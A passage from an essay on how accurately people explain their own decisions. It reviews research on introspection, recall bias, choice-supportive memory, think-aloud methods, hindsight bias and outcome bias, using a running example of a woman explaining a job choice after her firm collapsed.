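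A simpler possibility is that people know their weights because they set them. Someone might decide during the practice choices to go by size, and then do so. Her explanation would be true and based on private knowledge, but it would be knowledge of a plan, and Nisbett and Wilson always granted that people know their plans. This account is quite plausible for the homes task, because many people used only one attribute, but less so for the films.

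The conditions also favoured accurate answers. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, without saying that questions would follow, and asked the questions straight after the choices. Participants didn't know how any choice had turned out, because they never moved into the homes and the trailer came at the end. Ruth had no such instruction, and she answered her friend eighteen months later, after the firm had gone out of business.

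The questions also listed the real causes. People saw nine labelled attributes a hundred times and were then asked about the same nine. A shopper swayed by the position of a pair of stockings had no such list to remind her. The studies could hardly have detected an influence like position, and they excluded anyone who had chosen the option on the same side more than 80% of the time. This was a practical way to remove people who clicked carelessly, but it would also remove the people whom position had influenced most.

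A person who correctly reports what influenced a decision may have learned it only afterward. *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, a commentary on Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argues that people can know what influenced a decision even if that knowledge was not conscious, or had no effect, when they decided.

As a better test, Morris and colleagues suggest changing people's choices in a way they couldn't predict, for instance with subtle visual cues, and checking whether their reports change to match. If the reports did change, neither private theories nor plans would easily explain the match. For judging whether a particular explanation is true, though, the accuracy of people's reports matters more than where that accuracy comes from, and these results are the best evidence so far that people's explanations are accurate.

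### Money for charity

People have more reason to misreport how generous they are than how much they want a big kitchen. Ryan Carlson, one of Morris's co-authors, has tested whether they misreport their generosity, using the same kind of comparison.

Carlson, Yu and Crockett, in *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, asked people to make 52 choices between money for themselves and money for a charity. They modelled the difference in value between the two as

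ΔV = s − αc,

where s is the amount for the person, c is the amount for the charity, and α is how much she values a dollar for the charity compared with one for herself. Someone with an α of 0.5 gives up her own money only when the charity would get more than twice as much. The people also made 52 choices between two gift cards, and reported how strongly they had preferred one reward to the other. The reports and the fitted preferences had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.90, as high for charity as for gift cards or nearly so.

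That range includes the reports of 30 people who had also stated their preferences before making any choices. Those earlier statements can't have come from observing how they chose or from drawing inferences from their choices. They may have already known what they wanted, or they may have chosen to match what they had said. Either way, a person can give accurate weights without having observed her own decision process.

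*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, a 2023 preprint by Carlson and others, describes five further experiments with 2,191 people. Participants' reports of how much they wanted each outcome again matched their choices better than chance, and better than observers' guesses did. When the experimenters shifted people's social preferences, the reports shifted too. This is close to the test Morris and colleagues propose, although people may notice or guess a change in how generous they feel more easily than the effect of a subtle visual cue.

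The preprint also found that people whose motives departed from their own standards tended to distort how much they wanted to benefit others. For example, someone who believes she should be generous but keeps most of the money has an obvious reason to claim more generosity than she shows. This finding is narrower than the common suspicion that everyone overstates their good motives.

The high correlations are also compatible with people exaggerating their generosity. If everybody claimed to value the charity's money twice as much as they really did, the most generous people would still report the most generosity, and the correlation would be perfect.

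## Later memories compared with records made at the time

A researcher can find out how a delay as long as Ruth's affects an explanation by comparing what people say later with what was written down at the time. Epidemiologists have a lot of experience making this comparison, because much of their evidence about the causes of disease comes from asking people what they remember.

### How unequal memories create a false cause

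Suppose a researcher asks 100 patients with a disease and 100 healthy people whether they ever worked with a certain solvent. Twenty people in each group did, so the solvent has no connection with the disease. The patients have been searching their past for an explanation, and 90% of the exposed patients remember the solvent, compared with 60% of the exposed healthy people. Nobody reports an exposure that didn't happen.

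| | Really exposed | Report exposure | Report none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | 20 | 18 | 82 |
| 100 healthy people | 20 | 12 | 88 |

The usual measure here is the odds ratio, which is the odds of exposure among the patients divided by the odds among the healthy people. The true value is (20/80) / (20/80) = 1, meaning no association. The reports give

(18/82) / (12/88) = 1.61,

so the solvent seems to raise the odds of disease by 61%.

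Nobody in this example invented an exposure. The exposure looks like a cause only because the patients remembered more of their exposures than the healthy people did. If both groups had remembered 60% of their exposures, each would have reported 12 and the odds ratio would have been 1. Equal forgetting can still weaken a real association. If 40 of the patients had been exposed and both groups had remembered 60%, the true ratio would be 2.67 and the reported one 2.32.

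Asking more people makes the false result more convincing. With 200 people, the 95% interval around 1.61 runs from 0.73 to 3.55, and a careful researcher would suspect chance. With 10,000 people in each group, it would run from 1.49 to 1.74, and the result would look like a real finding. The same calculation applies if we replace the solvent with a founder who dodges questions about money, and the patients with people whose firms failed.

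*Two biases in incubation time estimation related to exposure* describes it as well known that patients remember exposures more accurately than healthy people. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* adds that seriously ill people often think hard about what could have made them ill, and fill in questionnaires more thoroughly. It recommends using registries and hospital data instead, because these don't depend on memory.

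The size of the bias varies. *Recall and selection bias in reporting past alcohol consumption among breast cancer cases* (1993) used a questionnaire that women had answered in 1986, before any of the cancers studied. Researchers later asked women who had developed breast cancer, and a random sample of those who hadn't, to recall their diet in 1985. They got replies from 494 women with breast cancer and 999 without. The odds ratio for breast cancer among women who had about two or more drinks a day, compared with non-drinkers, was 1.55 using the earlier answers and 1.42 using the later ones. The second figure was about 8% lower, whereas recall bias like that in the solvent example would have raised it. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the interval around 1.42 runs from 0.85 to 2.40. It also reflects who replied as well as what they remembered, because about a fifth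 of the women didn't return the second questionnaire.

Giovannucci and colleagues (1993) found a different result for fat in *A Comparison of Prospective and Retrospective Assessments of Diet in the Study of Breast Cancer*. A high-fat diet looked like a risk factor in the answers women gave after diagnosis, but not in those they had given before it. So a small bias for one exposure doesn't guarantee a small bias for another.

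The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *The Baby Hearts Study* compared what mothers remembered taking in pregnancy with their medical records. Agreement on medication was slightly lower among mothers of babies with heart defects than among other mothers, but the difference could be chance, and the first group also had to remember further back. The only clear difference was that mothers of babies with heart defects were less likely to report taking the folic acid recorded in their maternity notes, which would make folic acid look more protective than it is.

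### Smokers' accounts of a relapse

In *Remember That?*, Shiffman and colleagues (1997) made a similar comparison for something closer to a decision. They gave palmtop computers to people who were trying to stop smoking and asked them to record each lapse soon after it happened, including their mood, what they were doing and what had set it off. About twelve weeks later, the same people described a lapse from memory. The two accounts agreed poorly. People remembered feeling worse and smoking more cigarettes than they had recorded. Their memories also depended on whether they were smoking again when they were asked. A clinician who had only the later accounts could easily overestimate how much bad moods contribute to relapse.

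The number of cigarettes is a fact, the mood is a feeling, and what set off the lapse is a reason. Most other research covers only facts or feelings, and accurate memory for those doesn't show that people remember their reasons accurately. Ruth could remember both salaries and her excitement exactly and still be wrong about why she made her choice.

### Facts about the options

*Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000) tested whether people remember the facts in a way that favours what they chose. In one version, 142 Princeton students chose between two job candidates, Marisa and Luke. Each candidate had four good features, such as "quite intelligent", and four bad ones, such as "easily discouraged". Five minutes later, the students saw these features mixed with four new ones and said whether each had belonged to Marisa, Luke or neither. Other students chose between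 two blind dates or two room-mates, in some cases with a 45-minute gap before the memory test.

To score how far a person's memory favoured option A over option B, Mather and colleagues used

(good features credited to A + bad features credited to B) − (bad features credited to A + good features credited to B),

with each term as a proportion. They then put the scores on a common scale and checked whether people's memories favoured the option they had chosen. Everyone had read the same descriptions, so people with perfect memories would score the same whatever they chose.

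Memories favoured the chosen option in every version. The effect was largest among 172 students choosing between two room-mates. The scores of the 88 who picked one and the 84 who picked the other differed by nearly 0.9 standard deviations. Another 207 students crossed out the room-mate they didn't want instead of circling the one they did, and their memories were skewed the same way. Most of the skew was in memories of the good features.

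When people correctly recognized a feature they had seen, they still assigned it to the right person 74 to 87% of the time for good features and 84 to 95% for bad ones. They did worse at rejecting good features they had not been shown. Students choosing between the room-mates claimed to have seen 54% of the new good features, compared with 15% of the new bad ones.

This doesn't prove that choosing changes memory, because a student who happened to pay more attention to Marisa's good points may have remembered them better and chosen her because of them. The new features help rule out this explanation, since nobody could have noticed them before choosing. People tended to credit these to the chosen option too, but the effect was statistically significant in only three of the five groups.

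In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather told some people that they had chosen an option they had in fact rejected. These people's memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen. Because the experimenters had planted that belief, what people noticed before choosing can't explain this bias.

Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, review experiments in which people were given an option instead of choosing one. People didn't remember that option more favourably unless they thought somebody had picked it in their best interest. This fits the explanation from Mather and colleagues, who think people reason that they must have chosen the better option, so when they can't remember which option had a good feature, they guess that it was probably the one they chose. A stranger who knew only which room-mate a student had picked could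 make the same guess.

The review covers a dozen papers and finds solid evidence only for this error, crediting a feature to the wrong option, and only when people judge features from a list. It finds weaker evidence that people distort figures, remember things nobody told them, or selectively forget what counted against their choice. In experiments on choosing between patients who needed surgery, people did misremember figures in favour of their choice, but less so for the attribute that had most influenced it. If that holds generally, Ruth would be more likely to misremember the salary gap, which counted against the small firm, than whatever decided her choice.

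These experiments differ greatly from Ruth's situation. The longest delay in the review was two days. Ruth's friend also didn't give her a list of features to sort, and when Depping and Freund let people recall the options freely, they found no such bias. Mather and colleagues note that wanting to have chosen well could make the bias stronger in real decisions, but that people also remember important decisions in more detail, which leaves them less to guess.

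When the bias does occur, it can lead people to give a false reason for a choice. Suppose Ruth says she chose the small firm for its flexible hours but, according to the letters, only the insurer offered them. Her explanation must be wrong, unless she had already mixed up the letters when she chose. This is one of the few cases where a simple record can refute a stated reason without an experiment.

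People also misremember their own results. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly for bonuses and learned each time how they had ranked. The managers remembered their past performance as better than it was, and those with overly positive memories tended to be overconfident about their future performance. Such errors affect which decisions people try to explain, since a manager who has forgotten a bad quarter won't ask what she did to cause it.

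### Past feelings and attitudes

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science*, the psychologist Timothy Wilson, who wrote the 1977 review with Nisbett, uses the term "direct-access fallacy" for the belief that people can retrieve their old attitudes unaltered. He thinks people largely look at how they feel now and assume they felt the same before.

Bem and McConnell (1970), in *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena*, recorded students' views on how much control students should have over the curriculum, and later had them write essays arguing against those views. Students who felt free to refuse the task moved towards the position they had argued for. When asked what they had originally thought, they gave an answer close to their new opinion.

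In a 1998 study by Wilson and others, students who opposed legalizing marijuana chose between hearing a speech in favour of it and a recording with a subliminal message, based on which they thought would influence them less. Many picked the speech, but it changed students' attitudes and the subliminal message didn't. Those who heard the speech believed they had held their new view all along.

In *Reconstructing Memory for Emotions*, Levine (1997) studied supporters of Ross Perot, who withdrew from the 1992 American presidential race and later re-entered it. The supporters described their feelings just after he withdrew, then tried to recall those feelings after the election. Their memories had shifted towards feelings that fit their view of him after the election.

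Many attitudes hardly change, so it is often reasonable for people to assume that they used to feel as they do now. That assumption fails when something has happened in between, which is usually why someone is asking for an explanation. Ruth, for example, might have come to resent the founder after the collapse and now remember doubting him from the start. If so, she can no longer give "I really liked him" as a reason, even if it was the main one.

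People's theories about how events affect them may also distort their memories of past feelings. During the disputed American election of 2000, Wilson and two colleagues asked supporters of George W. Bush and Al Gore how they would feel if each man won. They asked how people felt a day after the Supreme Court's ruling, and four months later they asked people to recall those feelings. Bush supporters had overestimated how happy they would be, and Gore supporters how unhappy. Both groups overestimated their reactions in the same way when they looked back. Their feelings had probably cooled by then, so projecting them back should have produced milder memories. It seems more likely that they based both their predictions and their memories on a theory of how people feel when their candidate wins or loses.

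### Remembered reasons

The Psychologist describes a study that asked people on two occasions why they had acquired a CD. Only one in five gave consistent reasons. The most common change was to add new reasons later, though people also dropped earlier ones. No kind of reason lasted better than the others, although the researchers had expected some to. People who liked their CD more were more prone to forgetting.

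How bad this is depends on what counts as consistent. Suppose someone had four real reasons for buying an album and mentions two of them at random each time she is asked. Everything she says is true, but two of her answers will match exactly only one time in six, though they will share at least one reason five times in six. Honest, accurate but incomplete reports could therefore explain why people's answers are rarely identical, but it would be much harder to explain answers that rarely overlap at all.

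Even a perfect match between a later memory and an earlier record would be weak evidence that the explanation is correct. A person who bought an album because a friend had it, but believed from the start that she bought it for the lyrics, could give the same wrong answer for years. Similarly, the smokers in Shiffman's study recorded what they thought had set off a lapse soon after it happened. Comparing those records with their later memories tests whether they remembered their opinion, not whether it was correct.

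To test the opinion itself, a researcher also needs records of the possible causes. Wilson and others collected such records for moods in a 1982 study. College students rated their mood every day for five weeks and noted things that might affect it, such as how well they had slept and the day of the week. At the end, they estimated how closely each had been related to their mood. Their estimates were somewhat accurate but included several errors, and a separate group of students who guessed how such things relate to mood in general gave much the same answers. Wilson concluded that people have privileged information about themselves but that, on balance, it gives them little advantage over strangers.

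That result is less favorable than the one for homes and films, where the choosers clearly beat their observers. Part of the gap may come from the records. Over 35 days, a measured correlation between sleep and mood can easily be off by 0.3 in either direction, so a student who was right about herself could look wrong. Mood also isn't a choice. A person comparing two flats will almost certainly think about their size, but nobody decides to be cheerful by considering last night's sleep. And a correlation in a diary doesn't necessarily mean that sleep affected mood, since a quarrel could worsen both.

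### Keeping a record

Asking people at the time avoids relying on their later memories, but for many questions it's too late to do that. Schwarz (2007) gives the example of when a person first had back pain. Memory is usually the only source for this, so the best a researcher can do is ask in a way that helps people remember.

Records made at the time also contain errors. In one study, 232 smokers entering a quitting programme logged their cigarettes electronically. They later recalled smoking an average of 2.6 more cigarettes a day than they had logged for the same period. Their recalled figures clustered on multiples of ten, so their memory was clearly inaccurate to some extent, but they may also have smoked cigarettes without logging them.

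Recording a decision is harder, because the recording could change it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that this needn't happen if people think aloud, which means saying whatever passes through their mind as they work. Their case goes roughly like this:

1. A person working on a problem attends to a series of thoughts, many of them already in words.
2. Saying such a thought aloud takes time but requires no new information, so the next thought should be the same as it would have been in silence.
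3. Explaining a thought does require new information. The person has to look for a reason, which can send her thinking in another direction.
4. A report given later depends on what she can retrieve from memory, and some of the thoughts will be gone.

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) tested the second and third steps by combining 94 studies that compared people who spoke as they worked with people who worked in silence. Simply thinking aloud made people slower, but its average effect on performance was close to zero. Asking people to explain or describe what they were doing changed their performance, usually for the better.

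This is good evidence for Ericsson and Simon, but it comes from tasks with a right answer. Thinking aloud while choosing a job could push some people towards a higher salary and others towards a shorter walk, and there would be no right answer to reveal the effect. Thinking aloud may also change performance on some problems that do have a right answer. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse at insight problems, where the answer comes suddenly, when they tried to put their solutions into words.

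Their own 1993 experiment concerns the third step. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones. Half of them, chosen at random, first wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and received an unexpected offer to take one home, which they chose while the experimenter was out of the room.

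Of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons, 20 took a Monet or a Van Gogh. Only 14 of the 22 who had given reasons did so, and the other eight took a humorous poster. The formula for the probability of necessity gives a lower bound of

(8/22 − 1/21) / (8/22) = 0.87,

so about seven of those eight women would have chosen an art poster if nobody had asked them for reasons. The numbers are small, and if three women in the other group had taken a humorous poster instead of one, the bound would be only 61%. It is still a large effect for a request to jot down some thoughts, especially as the experimenter had told the women that they wouldn't have to hand them in.

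Wilson and colleagues think people write down the reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their liking to fit. Someone might love a Monet at first sight, try to explain why, notice that it shows a haystack in rather unpleasant colours, and decide she likes it less. They expected the original liking to return later. When they telephoned about three and a half weeks after the experiment, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than those who had not. But this was also true among those who had picked an art poster, so regret at having switched to a cat poster may not fully explain the difference.

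The effect probably doesn't extend to every decision. In earlier work by the same group, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, but knowledgeable people didn't. Someone choosing her fifth job may likewise know enough that analysing her reasons doesn't change her mind.

These results matter for anyone who keeps a decision diary, a record of important choices written before their outcomes are known. Answering the question "Why are you choosing this?" in the diary may change the choice. The written reasons might then be accurate, because writing them down helped make them the cause, but they would still be a poor guide to how the person decides when she isn't keeping a diary. Going by Ericsson and Simon's argument, it would be safer for her to note what she is thinking about without trying to justify it. She could also record the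 facts of each option and how likely she thinks the possible outcomes are, so that she can check for hindsight bias later.

Even an ideal record would be better evidence of what someone considered than of how much each consideration influenced them. Suppose Ruth had thought aloud into her phone all Friday evening, and mentioned the salary twelve times and the team three times. The salary might have mattered most to her, or she might have settled on the small firm by Wednesday and spent the evening talking herself out of regret about the money. How often she mentioned something is therefore weak evidence of how much it influenced her.

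Missing reasons are somewhat more informative. Ruth's message to her sister doesn't mention interesting work. Suppose her friend had thought there was a 50% chance that this was one of Ruth's conscious reasons, and a 70% chance that Ruth would have mentioned it if it was. The omission should then lower the friend's estimate to about 23%, which is useful but well short of proof. It also assumes that the two accounts give different reasons, when Ruth may now be using "interesting work" to mean leading a team.

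The order of the letters would also be missing from the recording, but Ruth never thought about it, so her friend could not tell from its absence whether the order mattered.

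## Experiments that reveal or withhold the outcome

When Ruth's friend asked why she took the job, they both knew that the firm had folded. Her message to her sister shows that her account has changed, but not that the collapse changed it, because she also had eighteen months to forget things. To isolate the effect of knowing an outcome, researchers tell some people the outcome and withhold it from others, or tell different people different outcomes.

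### A war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that began much of the research on hindsight bias, describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a 150-word passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence giving a different ending, which was a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Only one ending was true, so three groups read a false one. Everyone then used the passage to estimate how likely each ending had been.

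Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff ran the same test with other students and three other stories, one about a near-riot in Atlanta and two about patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, people who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

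That isn't necessarily a mistake, since Fischhoff grants that news of a Gurkha victory could teach a reader something about wars of this kind. In a second experiment, he therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. This made anything they had learned from the ending irrelevant, but their estimates for it were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it. In a third experiment, students guessed how students elsewhere had answered without knowing the ending. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't.

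The effect varied a good deal between stories. In the second experiment it averaged about 1 point for the war and between 8 and 14 points for each of the others. Fischhoff saw no reason for the difference except chance.

Ruth is more like the people in another study, by Fischhoff and Beyth, because they had to recall their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they estimated the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao or visiting Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates and said which events they thought had happened. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed hadn't. Their original forecasts had included many surprises, because too many of the events they considered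 very unlikely came true. The forecasts they remembered included almost none.

This method compares each person with her own record, but researchers cannot randomly assign whether an event happens, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Later researchers often avoid this problem by asking people to estimate facts, such as the populations of countries, and then revealing only some of the answers.

In a 2004 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Guilbault and colleagues found a modest average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. If nobody were biased, the figure would be 50%.

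Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have produced conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 (*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, 2021). They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people who learned the result of a study's first trial were more confident that later trials would repeat it than people who only imagined that result. The replication had 608 participants and an average effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, a page in an online atlas of replications.

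In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) preregistered a repeat of the second experiment, publishing their plan before collecting data. They tested 431 Brazilians and found no difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.37. That interval isn't centred near 0.12, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failed repeat, from 2024, but describes it in almost the same words, so it may be the same study.

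The size of the Brazilian sample doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. If each of the five groups had about 86 people, a comparison between two of them would detect an effect of 0.60 nearly every time. The choice of stories might matter more, since the war story produced only a weak effect in Fischhoff's own second experiment. Hindsight bias has appeared in so many other studies that one failure doesn't cast much doubt on its existence, but the failure is a good reason not to expect the bias every time someone reads about an unfamiliar event.

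### How an outcome changes what people remember

Ruth might say "I gave it even odds at the time", "It was bound to fail" or "I should have seen it coming". Psychologists call all three hindsight bias, but they are separate claims. The first is a false memory of her forecast, the second means the collapse was inevitable, and the third means it was foreseeable. If the firm had hidden its debts from everyone, Ruth could reasonably think that it was doomed and that no applicant could have known, and she could still remember writing "one in four". Her friend can check only the first claim against her message.

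The claims can also serve different purposes. Believing that the collapse was inevitable might console Ruth, since nothing she did at work could have prevented it, while believing that she could have foreseen it gives her a reason to blame herself. In *Hindsight bias in depression*, people imagined themselves in everyday situations that ended well or badly. Those with more symptoms of depression judged the bad endings, but not the good ones, to be more inevitable and more foreseeable. They also remembered their expectations as worse than they had been. For at least some people, these judgments shift together, even when they bring no comfort.

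Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer proposed in 2000 that false memories of a forecast are a by-product of learning. Their account works roughly like this:

1. A person judges which of two foods contains more cholesterol. She doesn't know, so she relies on clues, such as which food has more saturated fat. She is unsure about some of these clues too.
2. She learns that the cake has more cholesterol than the pie. This makes her think that the cake probably also has more saturated fat.
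3. Later she tries to remember her original answer. If she can, she reports it correctly.
4. If she can't, she works out the answer again from what she now believes about the clues, and takes the result for her original answer.

On this account, the bias comes from people who have forgotten. Suppose that 100 people each gave a firm a 25% chance of folding, and it folded. If 40 of them remember their estimate and the other 60 work it out again and get 45%, the average remembered estimate is

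0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 45% = 37%.

Forty people are exactly right and sixty are wrong by 20 points, so the group's average bias is 12 points even though nobody is off by that amount. Ruth's friend therefore can't correct her memory by subtracting the average bias.

Groß, Kreis and colleagues tested a related prediction in 2023. If people rebuild their estimates from general knowledge, then learning some countries' populations should change what they remember estimating for other countries, even if they haven't been told the correct answers for those. Their memories did change in this way, and they also got better at estimating populations they hadn't considered before. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2025) describes a repeat of the study with 300 people and a more familiar subject, the sugar content of foods. The bias and the learning went together there too. This is good evidence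 for Hoffrage's account, at least for numerical facts. It also means that people who show the bias may be learning something useful. Ruth may now be better at judging small firms, which would make her worse at remembering how she used to judge them.

### Making sense of the ending

The rebuilding account explains errors of memory well, but Fischhoff's students had no earlier estimate to forget. He thought that people who learn an outcome immediately try to fit it with what they know about the event. Facts that led towards the outcome then seem more important, other facts seem less so, and other endings become hard to imagine. He also considered that people might reason backwards from the outcome, which could hide the points where events might have gone differently, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turnings. Or they might start from a probability of 100%, because the event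 did happen, and not lower it enough.

Fischhoff had some evidence that the facts themselves look different afterwards. He asked students how important each fact in the passage had been in determining the outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7. These are some of the average ratings from a group of 80 students:

| Fact in the passage | No ending given | "The British won" | "The Gurkhas won" |
|---|---|---|---|
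| British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| The campaign was not glorious | 4.50 | 4.61 | 5.89 |
| The Gurkhas were brave and the territory suited their tactics | 5.50 | 4.61 | 4.11 |

The top two rows make sense, since officers who learn from their mistakes help to explain a British victory and an inglorious campaign fits a British defeat. But students who thought the Gurkhas had won gave less weight to the Gurkhas' courage and terrain than students who didn't know who had won, and it is hard to see how fitting a story to the ending would produce that result. Each group had only about 16 students, so some of these differences will be due to chance. Across all the facts, though, the ratings clearly depended on which ending people had read, even when Fischhoff asked them to ignore the ending.

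The ratings matter here because they concern causes, whereas most research on hindsight bias measures only probabilities. Ruth now thinks the founder's evasive answer about money was an important sign, and she might sincerely believe it would have seemed important to her at the interview.

Fischhoff also found that the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its odds rose when people learned it had happened. This fits the idea that people look for explanations when an outcome surprises them, but chance alone would produce some of this pattern. He measured the rise by dividing the odds given by people who knew the outcome by the odds given by people who didn't. Whenever the second group's estimate was too low by chance, the outcome looked unlikely and the rise looked large.

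### Judging a decision by its result

After a bad result, hindsight bias can make a reasonable decision look foolish because the result seems to have been likely all along. Outcome bias can occur even when people have the probabilities right. But a result can be fair evidence about a decision, so perhaps only part of its effect on people's judgment is bias.

Suppose people choose employers in one of two ways. Careful people read the accounts, and 70% of them end up at a firm that survives. Careless people don't, and only 50% do. Ruth's friend has no idea how Ruth chose and thinks it equally likely that she was careful or careless. Then the firm fails. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence,

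P(careful | failure) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375.

The friend should therefore lower the probability that Ruth was careful from 50% to 37.5%. If the friend lowered it to 20% instead, 12.5 points of the drop would be reasonable and the other 17.5 would be outcome bias. A success should raise the probability to 58.3%, a smaller change than the drop after a failure. When most firms survive, a failure is more informative than a success, so a person who reacts more strongly to failures isn't necessarily being unfair.

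One result is also rather weak evidence. If Ruth chose her next employer the same way and that firm failed too, the friend should still think there was a 26.5% chance that she was careful.

But if the friend already knows how Ruth chose, the firm's failure is no further evidence that she chose badly. If she never opened the accounts, for example, she was careless whether or not the firm survived. More generally, a judge who knows everything the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, has no reason to think better or worse of the decision after learning the result.

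In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. Each student rated both versions, which were placed far apart in the list.

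On average, students rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. In matched cases, they rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time. Many equal ratings came from students who remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the method probably understated the effect.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no, although all seven had done so. Four of the eight also said they hadn't considered outcomes, but they had. The sample is small, but these four made the same kind of mistake as Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who denied influences that had affected them.

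A student might still suspect that the doctor knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey's gambling experiment rules this out. A man chooses to gamble on an 80% chance of $300 instead of taking $200 for certain, and a fair roulette wheel decides whether he wins. He can't know where the wheel will stop, so the result is no evidence about his thinking. On a scale from −30 to 30, students still rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Students also thought less of him for taking the certain $200 if they learned that he would have won the gamble.

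*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. When the doctor made the decision, people rated it 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient made it, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. The effects, 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, were much larger than in the original study, perhaps because participants had no earlier answer to repeat. Neither study included people who heard no result, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

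Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most people in the replication thought they should take the outcome into account. The average answer was 4.3 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Some may have been thinking of the possible outcomes, such as the 8% risk of death, which should count. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, but they also rated the decision higher after a success, by 0.75 points, so the effect doesn't depend on believing that results should matter.

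The bias can also affect how people judge sources of advice. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people picked out pictures they had seen before, with recommendations from a computer program. After learning that the program had been wrong, people lost more trust in it if their own final answer was also wrong than if it was right. But the researchers didn't decide at random which final answers would be wrong, so something else about those trials, such as how hard the pictures were, could have contributed.

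### When the decision is one's own

In the medical and gambling experiments, participants judged other people's decisions. A person judging her own decision has less excuse for outcome bias, because she knows what she knew at the time, unless she has forgotten. If Ruth can't remember whether she looked at the accounts, the failure is evidence for her just as it is for her friend. She can also reasonably conclude from it that her usual way of choosing employers works less well than she thought.

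People seem to learn too much from their own results. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that it gave almost no evidence about whether the strategy was good.

It is less clear that people exaggerate how predictable their own failures were. Mark and Mellor (1991) asked people whether layoffs at a company had been foreseeable. Workers who had lost their jobs were the least likely to say yes, workers who had kept theirs were more likely, and other people in the community were the most likely. The laid-off workers may have been protecting themselves, since admitting that they could have foreseen the layoffs would raise the question of why they hadn't looked for other work. But the layoffs weren't random, so the groups may have had different information beforehand, and nobody had recorded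 what they expected.

Louie (1999) had people decide whether to buy a company's stock, then controlled whether they were told its value had risen or fallen. People showed hindsight bias when the news was good for them but not when it was bad. Louie and two colleagues later found a similar pattern among teams in a business game. So Ruth might be less inclined to say "I knew it" about the collapse than about a success, and her friend might be more inclined to say it for her.

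Studies of self-serving attribution ask people more directly what caused a success or failure. In a typical experiment, people do a task, hear that they did well or badly regardless of how they performed, and rate how much their ability, their effort, the difficulty of the task and luck contributed to the result. Other studies use real exams or imagined events. Mezulis and colleagues (2004) combined 266 such studies and found that people attributed good events more than bad ones to lasting and general features of themselves. The average effect was 0.96 standard deviations, much larger than the average for hindsight bias. It was 1.05 in American samples, 0.30 in Asian samples and 0.21 among people with depression.

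Miller and Ross pointed out in 1975 that people could credit themselves for successes and blame circumstances for failures even if they had no wish to think well of themselves. People usually try to succeed and expect to, so they see a success as the result of their efforts and a failure as something that happened despite them. A student who has passed nine exams out of ten can reasonably credit her ability if she passes the next one. If she fails, her ability hasn't changed since the last exam, so she has good reason to look for something unusual, such as a bad night's sleep or odd questions. Miller and Ross added that people can notice a connection between effort and results when trying harder improves their results, but not when they keep failing whatever they do.

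Both explanations fit the result for depression. People with depression may care less about protecting a good opinion of themselves, or may not have one to protect, but they may also expect to fail, so failure needs no special explanation. Comparing the student with an observer would help to separate the two. If Miller and Ross are right, someone who knows her record but has no motive to protect her pride should explain her results the same way she does. If she explains them more favorably than the observer does, motive becomes more likely, unless she knows something the observer doesn't.

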